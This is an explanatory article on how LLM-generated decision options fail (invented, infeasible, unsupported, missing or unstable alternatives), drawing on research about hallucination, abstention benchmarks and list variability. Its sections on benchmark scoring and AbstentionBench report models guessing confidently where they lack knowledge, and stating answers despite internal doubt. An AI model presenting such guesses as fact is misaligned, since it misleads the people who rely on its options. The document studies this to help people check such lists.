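# Checking decision options written by language models: nonexistent, infeasible and unsupported alternatives

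## What a decision alternative is and how a generated one can fail

A decision alternative, or option, is a course of action that a decision-maker could choose, such as a supplier, a medical treatment or a route to the airport. People have long listed alternatives themselves, asked an expert, or used a catalogue, which is an authoritative list of the options that exist, such as a hotel inventory or a product database. Many now ask a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. An LLM can name ten suppliers in a few seconds, but some may not exist, others may not deliver to the buyer's country, and its answer may include punctuality records that no document supports. Checking such a list differs from checking the facts in an essay because of the role alternatives play in a decision.

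### The parts of a decision

Decision analysts usually separate a decision into parts. Objectives are what the decision-maker wants, such as a low price or a short journey. Constraints are limits an option must respect to qualify, such as a budget, a date or a law. Evaluation means estimating how well each alternative serves the objectives, and choice means committing to one alternative. The decision analyst Keeney (2021) calls the definition of the decision, the objectives and the alternatives its "front-end" elements, because they frame everything that comes after. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) sorts the ways LLMs can help using an older scheme by Herbert Simon, which has three phases. In the intelligence phase, someone recognises a problem and gathers information. In the design phase, they set criteria and identify alternatives, and in the choice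 phase, they pick one. People often go back to an earlier phase, but they choose from whatever alternatives the design phase supplied.

In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) let X be the set of all alternatives a person might ever face and define a choice problem as a nonempty subset A of X. A rational chooser has a preference ranking, is aware of the set of possible alternatives, and takes the best one. Formally, they solve max u(x) for x in A, where u(x) is the value of option x. The awareness assumption may fail when the person chooses from a generated list. *Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory* describes a model of rational choice in which the actions that agents rank are both feasible and believed to be feasible. If F is the set of options a person could actually carry out and L is the list an LLM has given them, the person maximises over L, using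 values based partly on the claims in the list. L may include options outside F or omit good options in F, and the claimed values may differ from the real ones.

An LLM that gives the wrong year for a treaty has made one false statement, which a reader can correct by looking up the year. An option such as "Hotel Miramar, €95, near the station" also implies that the traveller could stay there, and later steps that compare prices and distances assume this is true. The prompts in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) make the same kind of assumption. The analytic hierarchy process derives weights for criteria, and scores for options, from pairwise comparisons. One prompt gives the LLM a question and its alternatives, then asks it to name three to five criteria, weight them, score each alternative from 1 to 9, add up the scores and select the best. No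 step checks whether an alternative exists or whether anyone could choose it. This does no harm when the alternatives come from a sound source. When another LLM call has written them, the procedure scores invented options in the same way as real ones, and may well rank an invented one first, because an invented hotel can match every wish in the request.

An error in one option can also distort the choice among the others. Osborne and Rubinstein retell a story from Luce and Raiffa about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who chooses salmon at $2.50 over steak at $4.00. The waiter then tells him that the kitchen also has fried snails and frog's legs. The diner detests both, but he switches to steak because a restaurant that serves snails probably cooks a good steak. If the waiter was mistaken about the snails, the diner has switched to a more expensive dish for a bad reason. Removing the snails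 from the menu afterwards does not help him unless he also chooses again.

A missing option is even harder to notice, because there is no false statement to check. *Creative Alternatives*, a teaching sheet from the Decision Education Foundation, states that nobody can choose an alternative they have not thought of.

### Five ways for a list to fail

An LLM writes a list one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) describes this as predicting successive tokens from the preceding context. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure draws one, and the program adds it to the text. The probability of a whole hotel name is therefore the product p(first token | prompt) × p(second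 token | prompt and first token) × …, and this calculation does not include looking the name up in an inventory. Sampling normally involves chance, so a second run may start with a different hotel, which changes the context for every later entry. Many products also give the model tools for fetching outside data. OpenAI documents three common ones: calling another company's service, querying a database, and searching for passages close in meaning to the request. The results are added to the prompt and make tokens that agree with them more probable. However, the model still writes the final list by the same procedure and may add a hotel that is not in the database. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new tools for building AI agents* similarly notes that links to sources in web search do not guarantee a correct answer.

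The Decision Education Foundation describes good alternatives as under the decision-maker's control, significantly different from one another, potentially attractive and doable. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of LLM skills, similarly defines option generation as developing viable courses of action that differ meaningfully and that someone could implement within the constraints. It lists comparing and selecting options as a separate skill, so a model might do well at one and badly at the other. The failures below are departures from these standards, except for instability, which shows up only when someone asks the model the same question more than once.

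| Failure | What goes wrong | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated option | The model presents as real an option that names a nonexistent thing | A coding assistant recommends a software package that no package registry holds |
| Infeasible option | Everything in the option exists, but it breaks a constraint of the decision | An itinerary allows ten minutes for a change of trains that takes twenty-five |
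| Unsupported option | The decision-maker could carry it out, but no evidence stands behind a claimed effect or attribute | A list of migraine remedies credits a herbal tea with halving attacks, and nobody has ever studied the tea |
| Omission or repetition | An important option is missing, or one option appears several times in different words | Five ways of getting a child to school include three versions of driving and no bus |
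| Instability | The same request yields a different list on another run | A shopper asks twice for five dishwashers under €600, and only two models appear both times |

An unsupported claim can still be true, and the tea might work. But the reader cannot tell from the list, and its confident wording makes the tea look as well tested as the drug on the line above. One text can also fail in more than one way. Freyer and colleagues note that an LLM drafting clinical documentation may both add statements that the patient's record does not support and leave out relevant ones.

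In three studies, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008, *Generating Objectives*) found that people make omissions too, consistently leaving out nearly half of their own objectives when they faced consequential decisions. If a person forgets to mention an objective in the prompt, the list will probably neglect it, and the fault then lies only partly with the model. Instability matters when the best dishwasher appears in only one run out of four, but it does no harm if forty dishwashers would suit the shopper equally well and she gets a different five each time.

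No single check catches all of these failures. Suppose a traveller asks an LLM for a hotel room in Lisbon on 14 May, under €150, with a step-free entrance. If the LLM lists a hotel that does not exist, a search of a complete hotel inventory will find no match. If the hotel exists but is fully booked that night, the same search will find it, and only live availability for 14 May will show the problem. If the hotel has a free room but the LLM is wrong that its entrance is step-free, the booking system will still accept the reservation. To catch that error before she arrives, the traveller needs evidence about the building itself, such as a recent photograph, an access survey or a phone call to someone who has seen the entrance.

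The false description matters more to some travellers than to others. If the traveller has a heavy suitcase, a step-free entrance is a preference, and the error makes a hotel she could still use look better than it is. If she uses a wheelchair, the entrance is a constraint, and the unsupported claim makes an infeasible option look feasible. A checker therefore has to know the constraints of the particular decision to put an option in the right row of the table. Even if all five hotels on her list pass these checks, the list may have other faults. It may leave out a cheaper accessible guesthouse, which she could discover only by comparing the list with a wider one. Two of the five may be the same building under an old name and a new one, which she could detect by comparing addresses. A second request might also bring up other hotels, and she would have to make that request to find out.

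### Phantom alternatives

Researchers studied options that nobody can take long before LLMs existed. *Decision Structuring with Phantom Alternatives* (Farquhar and Pratkanis, 1993) defines a phantom alternative as an "illusory choice option" that looks real but is for some reason unavailable when the decision-maker chooses. Examples include a sold-out concert and a bargain television that a shop advertises to draw in customers but never has in stock. Hallucinated and infeasible options, as defined above, are both phantoms, but unsupported options are not, because the decision-maker can choose them.

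Classical models of choice assume that phantoms leave the probability of choosing each remaining option unchanged. A Carnegie Mellon University project set out to test this assumption, and its grant summary (National Science Foundation, 1988) distinguishes known, unknown and uncertain phantoms. These categories fit generated lists well. An invented hotel is at first an unknown phantom to the traveller. A general warning that the list may contain mistakes makes every entry uncertain, including the good ones. Only checking that particular hotel makes it a known phantom, which she can then set aside.

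Unknown phantoms cause most of their harm during screening. *Rational Choice and the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives* (Seidl and Traub, 1996) quotes Farquhar and Pratkanis's example from poultry farming. Farmers choose breeds by official egg-laying tests, and some of the best performers are experimental or foreign birds that nobody sells. A farmer may first cut hundreds of breeds to a handful by dominance screening, which discards any option that another option equals or beats on every attribute and beats on at least one. When he learns that the winner is not for sale, he usually picks from the remaining handful without reconsidering the breeds that the phantom eliminated.

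The same thing can happen with four hotels. Hotel P costs €90 and is five minutes from the station, A costs €100 and is eight minutes away, B costs €80 and is twenty minutes away, and C costs €120 and is three minutes away. P is cheaper and nearer than A, so screening removes A. It removes nothing else, since B is cheaper than P and C is nearer. If P then turns out to be full, or not to exist, the traveller is left with B and C, although A may well suit her better than either. To guard against this, Seidl and Traub take up a suggestion by Farquhar and Pratkanis to record how many other options dominate each one. A's count is one, so when P drops out it falls to zero and A returns to the shortlist. A simpler safeguard is to check availability before screening, though on a long list that may take more effort than most people are willing to make.

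Farquhar and Pratkanis think an unavailable option, or phantom, can give useful information about the boundaries of a decision problem and so prompt people to restructure it and find new options. If the ideal hotel is full on 14 May, the traveller may ask whether she could come on the 15th. They therefore advise decision-makers to consider phantoms openly when structuring a decision, rather than just delete them. Their guidelines cover how to recognise phantoms, use the information in them, counteract the biases they cause (some of which experiments have since measured), avoid deception and guard against a suboptimal choice.

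It is unclear how far the constructive half of this advice applies to hallucinated options. A full hotel still shows that somebody in Lisbon offers a step-free room near the station for €90, so it is reasonable to search for another. If an LLM made the hotel up, the traveller should draw no conclusion from its price, because it isn't evidence about the market. The suggestion may still give her a useful idea to look into, such as staying in a converted convent.

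### Where generated options enter decisions

The most familiar way to get alternatives from an LLM is to ask for advice in a chat window. Eigner and Händler see a use for LLMs in all three of Simon's phases, and in the design phase they expect models to propose alternatives that the decision-maker might not otherwise have considered. They also list hallucination and over-reliance, the failure to correct a wrong recommendation, among the risks. Dedicated decision software began offering generated alternatives early. 1000minds' *Keeping humans in charge of AI assisted decision-making* (2023) announced an assistant that suggests criteria for a decision, such as comparing electric cars, and can add examples of cars to consider, which the user then adapts. Recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, products or hotels, can use an LLM to write the suggestions as well as to rank them.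 Freyer and colleagues report that researchers are studying LLMs as support for physicians' diagnostic reasoning. A policy team may ask an LLM for ways to cut traffic in a town centre.

In all these cases a person normally reads the list before anyone acts on it, but planning agents and coding assistants can act first. An agent is an LLM system that selects tools, requests information and acts on intermediate findings, so it may propose three flights and book one within the same run. A coding assistant with permission to install packages can suggest a package and install it before the programmer has read its name.

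Since September 2026 some developers have used a different kind of program, the decision model, to make the choice itself. Kumari (2026) explains in *What is Jev* that a conventional LLM generates text token by token, whereas Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, returns a choice, a score or a yes/no probability for a decision that the developer has defined. OpenAI announced a rival, the Decisions API, on 29 September and has since opened it to all customers, according to UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*. Freyer and colleagues point out that TypeSafe's description of Jev as free of hallucinations means only that the output is guaranteed to match the specified schema, which fixes the answers the program may return. A decision model given a list of five hotels will return one of the five, and an invented hotel on that list is a valid answer. A decision model can still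 choose wrongly when all the options are real. Freyer and colleagues gave 13 decision models 1,273 medical examination questions, each with the correct answer among four options, and the models picked it between 67.71 and 89.08 per cent of the time.

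## Why language models propose options that do not hold

An LLM that writes its own recommendations can invent a hotel that does not exist. Traditional recommender systems cannot do this because they rank or retrieve items from an existing stock, though they may still suggest an unsuitable hotel. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists hallucinated recommendations among the new risks. Researchers have a mathematical theory of why models invent things, but they have less evidence on other reasons why a generated list fails, such as a request for more options than exist or a long set of conditions that one option must meet together.

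### Rare facts

An LLM first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Later stages, together called post-training, teach it to follow instructions and give useful answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" links writing statements to judging whether they are valid. In its Is-It-Valid problem, half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are drawn at random from all plausible errors, and the task is to sort them. Any language model can do this because it gives every statement a probability. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above some threshold, and as an error otherwise. Suppose the model gives many true statements a probability below the threshold. If its probabilities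 match the training text overall, the statements below the threshold must together get as much probability as those true statements have in the training text. Each of those true statements can get only a tiny amount from the model, so most of that probability goes to errors, and the model will sometimes write them.

To state this exactly, let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| the number of statements in each. Let err be the probability that the model writes a statement from E, and m the share of the mixed pile that it mislabels when the threshold is 1/|E|. Finally, take all the statements above the threshold and let δ be the gap between the total probability the model gives them and the total probability they have in the training distribution. Then

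err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The gap δ is a weak measure of calibration. Pretraining pushes it towards zero, because as long as a gap remains, rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would make the model fit the text better.

Suppose 100 small towns have one guesthouse each, and 1,001 names would sound plausible for each guesthouse. There are then 100 true statements about a guesthouse's name and 100,000 false ones. The training text named the guesthouses in 70 of the towns. A calibrated model gives each of those 70 true statements a probability of 1 per cent and spreads the remaining 30 per cent evenly over the 30,030 plausible statements about the other towns, which leaves each of them just below 1/100,000. As a sorter, the model therefore mislabels the 30 unfamiliar true statements, which make up 15 per cent of the pile, so m = 0.15. With |V|/|E| = 0.001 and δ = 0, its error rate when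 writing must be at least 29.9 per cent. The actual rate is 29.97 per cent, because one in 1,001 of its guesses about the unfamiliar towns is right.

For models that answer prompts, the theorem replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, divided by the smallest number of plausible wrong ones. This weakens the guarantee for many decisions, because they have more valid answers than a question about someone's birthday, which has only one. A traveller, for example, could stay in any of several hundred Lisbon hotels. With 400 valid answers and 4,000 plausible wrong ones, the subtracted term rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

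A second theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. It uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by N, the number of training examples. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to meet new ones, and the share of single sightings estimates how often. If K is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any prompt (364 for a birthday), then with a probability of at least 99 per cent

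err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues sum this up by saying that if 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This is approximately true when N, the number of examples, is very large. With δ = 0, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 19.3 per cent for ten billion examples but only 7.7 per cent for a million.

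The existence of a three-room guesthouse that one blogger has mentioned is a fact of this kind, unlike that of a large chain hotel. However, models sometimes invent items even when the real ones are mentioned often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that false references to books and articles have been a prominent kind of hallucination, even though books and articles usually appear in many places. They suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. Models may have the same problem with the names of hotels and software packages.

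The mathematics is sound under its assumptions, but it does not predict how often a chat product will invent a hotel. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper he co-wrote, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical", though the 2026 paper reports that later experiments largely corroborate the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination. The bounds apply to pretrained models and need not hold after post-training, when a model can decline to answer. They also assume error-free training text. Real text includes out-of-date directories and plain mistakes, so the researchers expect higher error rates.

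*Innovation* (2026) builds on a framework by Kalai and Vempala and points out one of its limits. The framework defines a fact as whatever belongs to the distribution of documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. This would be the wrong test for a decision aid, because a guesthouse can exist without a written record.

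### Scoring that rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it has little information. Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers use to compare models discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed in 2025 scored answers this way. Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining. For example, a model with a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point by guessing and zero by abstaining.

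OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, although that model made nearly three times as many errors.

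The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, a model with probability q of being right earns an average of q − (1 − q)L points by answering. This is more than zero only when q is above L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 above 90 per cent. (The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but its formula gives 3, as does the later paper.) The right penalty depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for how much weight a lift can carry.

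In 2026 they tested this scheme, which they call an open rubric, on four models using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, which subtract wrong answers from right ones.

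| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed many errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wants to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 point for a mistake, the safeguard raised every model's score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than never answering, even though the questions stated the penalty.

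This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing, but weaker evidence that they cause the guessing people see in everyday use. OpenAI itself writes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and the experiment did not train a model under the new scoring. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary questions rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model that behaves well when the prompt states one might still guess when a traveller just asks for a hotel. Their three categories of right, wrong and abstain also suit lists poorly. Kalai and colleagues count an open-ended answer as an error if any part is false, so a list of ten hotels with one invented is treated the same as a list with all ten invented, although they say that degrees of hallucination would be natural here.

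*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about training. It collects over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. The researchers compared versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Abstention rose in most situations after the early stages, which used example answers and human preferences, and fell after the last stage, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could verify as correct. The researchers suspect that the reward itself caused the drop, which fits the incentive argument, but this comparison covers only one family of models.

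### Knowledge the model does not have

A model's training text ends on some date, so it won't record that a hotel closed the following week. Other facts never enter the text, such as a warehouse's current stock, a family's budget or a school's rules about who may collect a child. Without these facts, a model can still write a fluent option that fits the general pattern of such requests. AbstentionBench gives some evidence of how often models point out that they lack necessary information.

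In one of the benchmark's examples, a person asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. Models abstained on almost none of the unanswerable questions in MediQ, one of the benchmark's medical question sets. The benchmark also uses FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and treats a question as unanswerable if its answer has changed since the model's training. Models that were better at answering FreshQA questions tended to be worse at abstaining on the outdated ones, so good general knowledge does not indicate that a model will warn about an outdated recommendation.

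A link to the stock database can supply a missing stock figure, but some knowledge is not in any database. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (Kovalerchuk and Fegley, 2026) discusses a research team deciding whether to apply for a grant. Whether an application is worth the effort depends on the judgement of experienced members, who may never have written it down. Retrieval finds only recorded knowledge, so the paper proposes asking the expert directly. The expert accepts or rejects combinations of yes/no factors, such as whether the team has enough resources and whether its approach is new. Twenty such factors produce over a million combinations, but the expert need not see them all, because if one is acceptable, any other that is at least as good on every factor should be too.

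According to the paper's calculations, a model's guess at an expert's decision rule can reject nearly all the options the expert would accept, even when the two rules seldom disagree. Suppose ten yes/no factors give 1,024 possible options. The expert accepts any option that is good on the first five factors, and the model accepts any that is good on the last five. They disagree about only 62 options, or 6 per cent, but the model rejects 31 of the 32 that the expert would accept. The paper's error rates near 100 per cent also come from constructed decision rules, so they show what could go wrong but do not measure how LLMs answer experts.

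### Requests with no room for "none"

Users sometimes ask for more options than exist. For example, a user might ask for ten wheelchair-accessible guesthouses in a village that has only six. If the model lists ten different guesthouses, at least four must be wrong. In general, when only k options qualify, a list of n different options contains at least n − k bad ones. A test that only counts the entries would pass the list of ten and fail an accurate list of six.

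AbstentionBench included questions with false premises, which Kirichenko and colleagues found persistently difficult for models. Even Qwen 2.5 32B, which had the best overall results among the models they compared, often gave a definite answer instead of pointing out the wrong assumption. The benchmark did not measure the effect of asking for a set number of options. A false assumption about that number seems likely to have a similar effect to other false premises, though a model asked for a longer list can also easily stop early.

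Models sometimes notice a flaw without objecting to it. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that these steps can express doubt even when the final answer is confident. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly (2025)* similarly reports that such models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, yet fail to say that a problem has no solution.

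Changing the instructions helps somewhat. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question, describing situations in which the model should not give a definite answer. It made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with few unnecessary refusals, but they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness. Still, anyone who builds a decision aid can easily ask for "up to ten options, or none if nothing qualifies". The wording of a request also affects which options appear, a separate effect that the next section covers.

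### Constraints that must hold together

Suppose a traveller has nine requirements for a trip, such as budget, dates, room type and connections. If an LLM's proposals meet each requirement 92 per cent of the time, and the requirements are independent, they meet all nine about 47 per cent of the time (0.92⁹). A model can therefore look reliable on every requirement and still produce an unusable plan more than half the time. For 90 per cent of its proposals to meet all nine, it would have to meet each requirement about 98.8 per cent of the time.

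Real constraints are not independent. A hotel with a lift is more likely to have a step-free entrance, and a hotel with a low price is less likely to be central. If each of nine requirements fails in 8 per cent of proposals, the share of proposals that meet every requirement can be anywhere from 28 per cent, when no proposal fails more than one, to 92 per cent, when the same proposals fail all nine. Only tests of whole proposals can narrow this range, and travel-planning benchmarks include such tests.

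The arithmetic explains why small error rates add up, but not why a model misses a particular constraint. Sometimes the reason is that the problem is computationally hard. Kalai and colleagues list this as a separate source of error, because the limits that apply to every algorithm also apply to language models. For example, finding a timetable that satisfies many interacting conditions may take a long search even when all the facts are in the prompt.

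### What larger models, reasoning and search change

Newer models do better on factual questions. On SimpleQA, o4-mini scored 24 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro scored 71 per cent, though the two models differ in much besides size. OpenAI explains that spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, which arbitrary rare facts do not. Size also seems to have little effect on how often models abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference in average abstention between Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

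Reasoning helps when the model already has the facts and must work something out. In 2025 tests by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted one. Working through an itinerary in the same way might catch a missed connection. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models with extra training for reasoning abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models they came from, and often made up the missing information. Letting one of them reason for longer raised accuracy without improving abstention. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a reasoning model can still abstain often. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on over half of SimpleQA. Developers' training choices probably matter more than reasoning itself.

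Search and database tools address missing facts most directly. They can supply a hotel's current opening status or a rare name that appeared once in the training text, if someone has recorded the fact and the tool can reach it. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations, but add that it does not remove the incentive to guess when a search finds nothing. If no Lisbon hotel meets the traveller's conditions, even a perfect search will return an empty result, and the model must still report that.

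## How much the list changes, and what the model's confidence is worth

A traveller who asks an LLM twice for five hotels in Lisbon will often get two different lists. Experiments from 2026 show that some lists change a great deal between runs while others barely change. They also show that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether an option exists, so an invented hotel may get as high a confidence score as a real one. Comparing several answers to the same question works better, though a model can also repeat its mistakes.

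### Why the same request gives different lists

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the program draws each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability p to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose two tokens that would start different hotel names have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At a temperature of 1, the program draws the first token 60 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it draws that token 69 per cent of the time, and at 0 it always does.

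A temperature of 0 should therefore produce the same text every time, but with hosted models it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in one batch, and the software may group its additions differently depending on the batch's size. The traveller's request can therefore get slightly different token probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the program picks, and the rest of the text may then change too.

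Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the change raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42, even after some optimisation.

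Products that search the web may also find different pages each time. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues sent 117 real users' shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews three times each, usually a few hours apart. When ChatGPT answered the same question twice, only 26 per cent of the websites it displayed appeared in both answers. Lists also change without search. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) reports on six requests for business recommendations, such as accounting software, each repeated six times. The top recommendation changed for four of the six requests with search on and for four with it off, although the researchers had fixed the model version.

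Providers can also update a model without telling its users. ChatGPT's page for logged-out users does not show which model wrote the answer. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues that found large changes between two dated versions of the same commercial model. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) compared answers to 250 questions in February and September 2026. With all answers pooled, the top brand was the same in both months for 88.8 per cent of the questions. For Perplexity alone, the figure was 73.6 per cent. Its answers had also become about a third shorter, but the researchers could not see what the company had changed. To notice such changes, a developer can record the date and model version of every list and send the same few test requests each week.

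### Wording, framing and order

Sometimes a new wording should change the list because it gives the model more information. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked six models 40 times each for up to five brands of cordless drill, without web search. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared on every list, and the well-established brand Craftsman appeared on none. When the researchers described particular buyers, such as someone who watches tutorials and builds things at weekends, Craftsman appeared on 35.4 per cent of the lists. When they used language from Craftsman's marketing, this rose to 81.3 per cent. The models evidently had information about Craftsman but did not list it in response to the short request.

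A change in a model's answer is harder to justify when two requests contain the same information. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested for such changes in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, using 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each decision appeared with four chances of a good outcome (20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent) and in three wordings, which made 2,880 prompts. One wording stated the chance of success, one stated the chance of failure, and one was neutral. Seven models had to say whether the person should go ahead by answering "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

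The answer differed between the success and failure versions in 32.4 per cent of comparisons, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 per cent. The most common change was from "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure. Every model was affected, at rates from 21.6 per cent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model.

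To find out how much of this was random, Zhang and colleagues gave three of the models conversational versions of 32 decisions and repeated each prompt three times. Answers to the same prompt differed in 7.1 per cent of comparisons, compared with 34.3 per cent when one prompt stated the chance of success and the other the chance of failure. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

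Stating both probabilities in every prompt, for example "an 80 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of failure", worked best. It cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent, which is about the level of chance. Telling the model to work out both probabilities itself cut the rate only to 22.8 per cent. A decision aid could add the missing probability automatically before the request reaches the model. The researchers point out that consistent advice can still be bad. The experiment also concerned advice about one proposed action, so it does not show how framing affects a list of options.

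When one model call lists hotels and another ranks them, the order of the list can matter too. The second call's answer depends on the whole prompt, so reversing the list may change which hotel ranks first. A developer can test for this by shuffling the list several times, ranking it each time, and counting how often the same hotel ranks first.

### Measuring the variation

The Jaccard index measures how much two lists overlap. It divides the number of options on both lists by the number on at least one of them:

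J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the traveller's first list is Avenida, Bela Vista, Castelo, Douro and Estrela, and her second is Bela Vista, Avenida, Castelo, Fado and Glória. The lists share three hotels and contain seven different ones, so the index is 3/7, or 0.43. The index would be 0.67 if the lists shared four hotels, and 0.11 if they shared only one.

The table shows the average overlap that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found between answers to the same shopping question. The last column converts each figure into the number of products that two five-product lists would share, although the real lists varied in length.

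| Service | Mean Jaccard index | Products shared by two lists of five |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.178 | 1.5 |
| Gemini | 0.287 | 2.2 |
| Google AI Overviews | 0.421 | 3.0 |

These figures are somewhat too low, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Still, ChatGPT's answers overlapped with each other about as little as with those from AI Overviews. In the drill experiment, by contrast, every pair of lists had an index of 1. That experiment asked for brands rather than products and used no web search, and drills may have a few dominant brands. A developer should therefore measure the variation on the kind of request that the decision aid will receive.

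The Jaccard index ignores order, which matters if people look mainly at the top of a list. Rank-biased overlap takes order into account. If A_d is the share of options that two lists have in common among their first d entries, and k is the length of the shorter list, then

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p·A₂ + p²·A₃ + … + p^(k−1)·A_k)

where a smaller p gives more weight to the top. The two Lisbon lists have different hotels in first place, so A₁ is 0. They have the same two hotels in the first two places, so A₂ is 1, and the next three values are 1, 0.75 and 0.6. With p = 0.9 the result is 0.27. Because the sum stops after five entries, even two identical lists would score only 0.41, so these scores mean little without the length of the lists.

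In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) used both measures on four AI search services, repeating German-language questions up to ten times within about a day. The average Jaccard index for the brands in the answers was 0.33 for sporting goods, 0.46 for telecommunications and 0.48 for consumer electronics. In a separate collection, answers from consecutive days overlapped somewhat more, between 0.45 and 0.59. Since answers varied at least as much within a day as between days, chance alone could account for most of the daily changes.

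Many users care most about whether the same option comes first each time. A simple measure is the share of pairs of runs that have the same top option. If six runs put Avenida first four times and two other hotels first once each, 6 of the 15 pairs agree, or 40 per cent. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* used a stricter test, which counted a request as unstable if the top recommendation changed even once in six runs.

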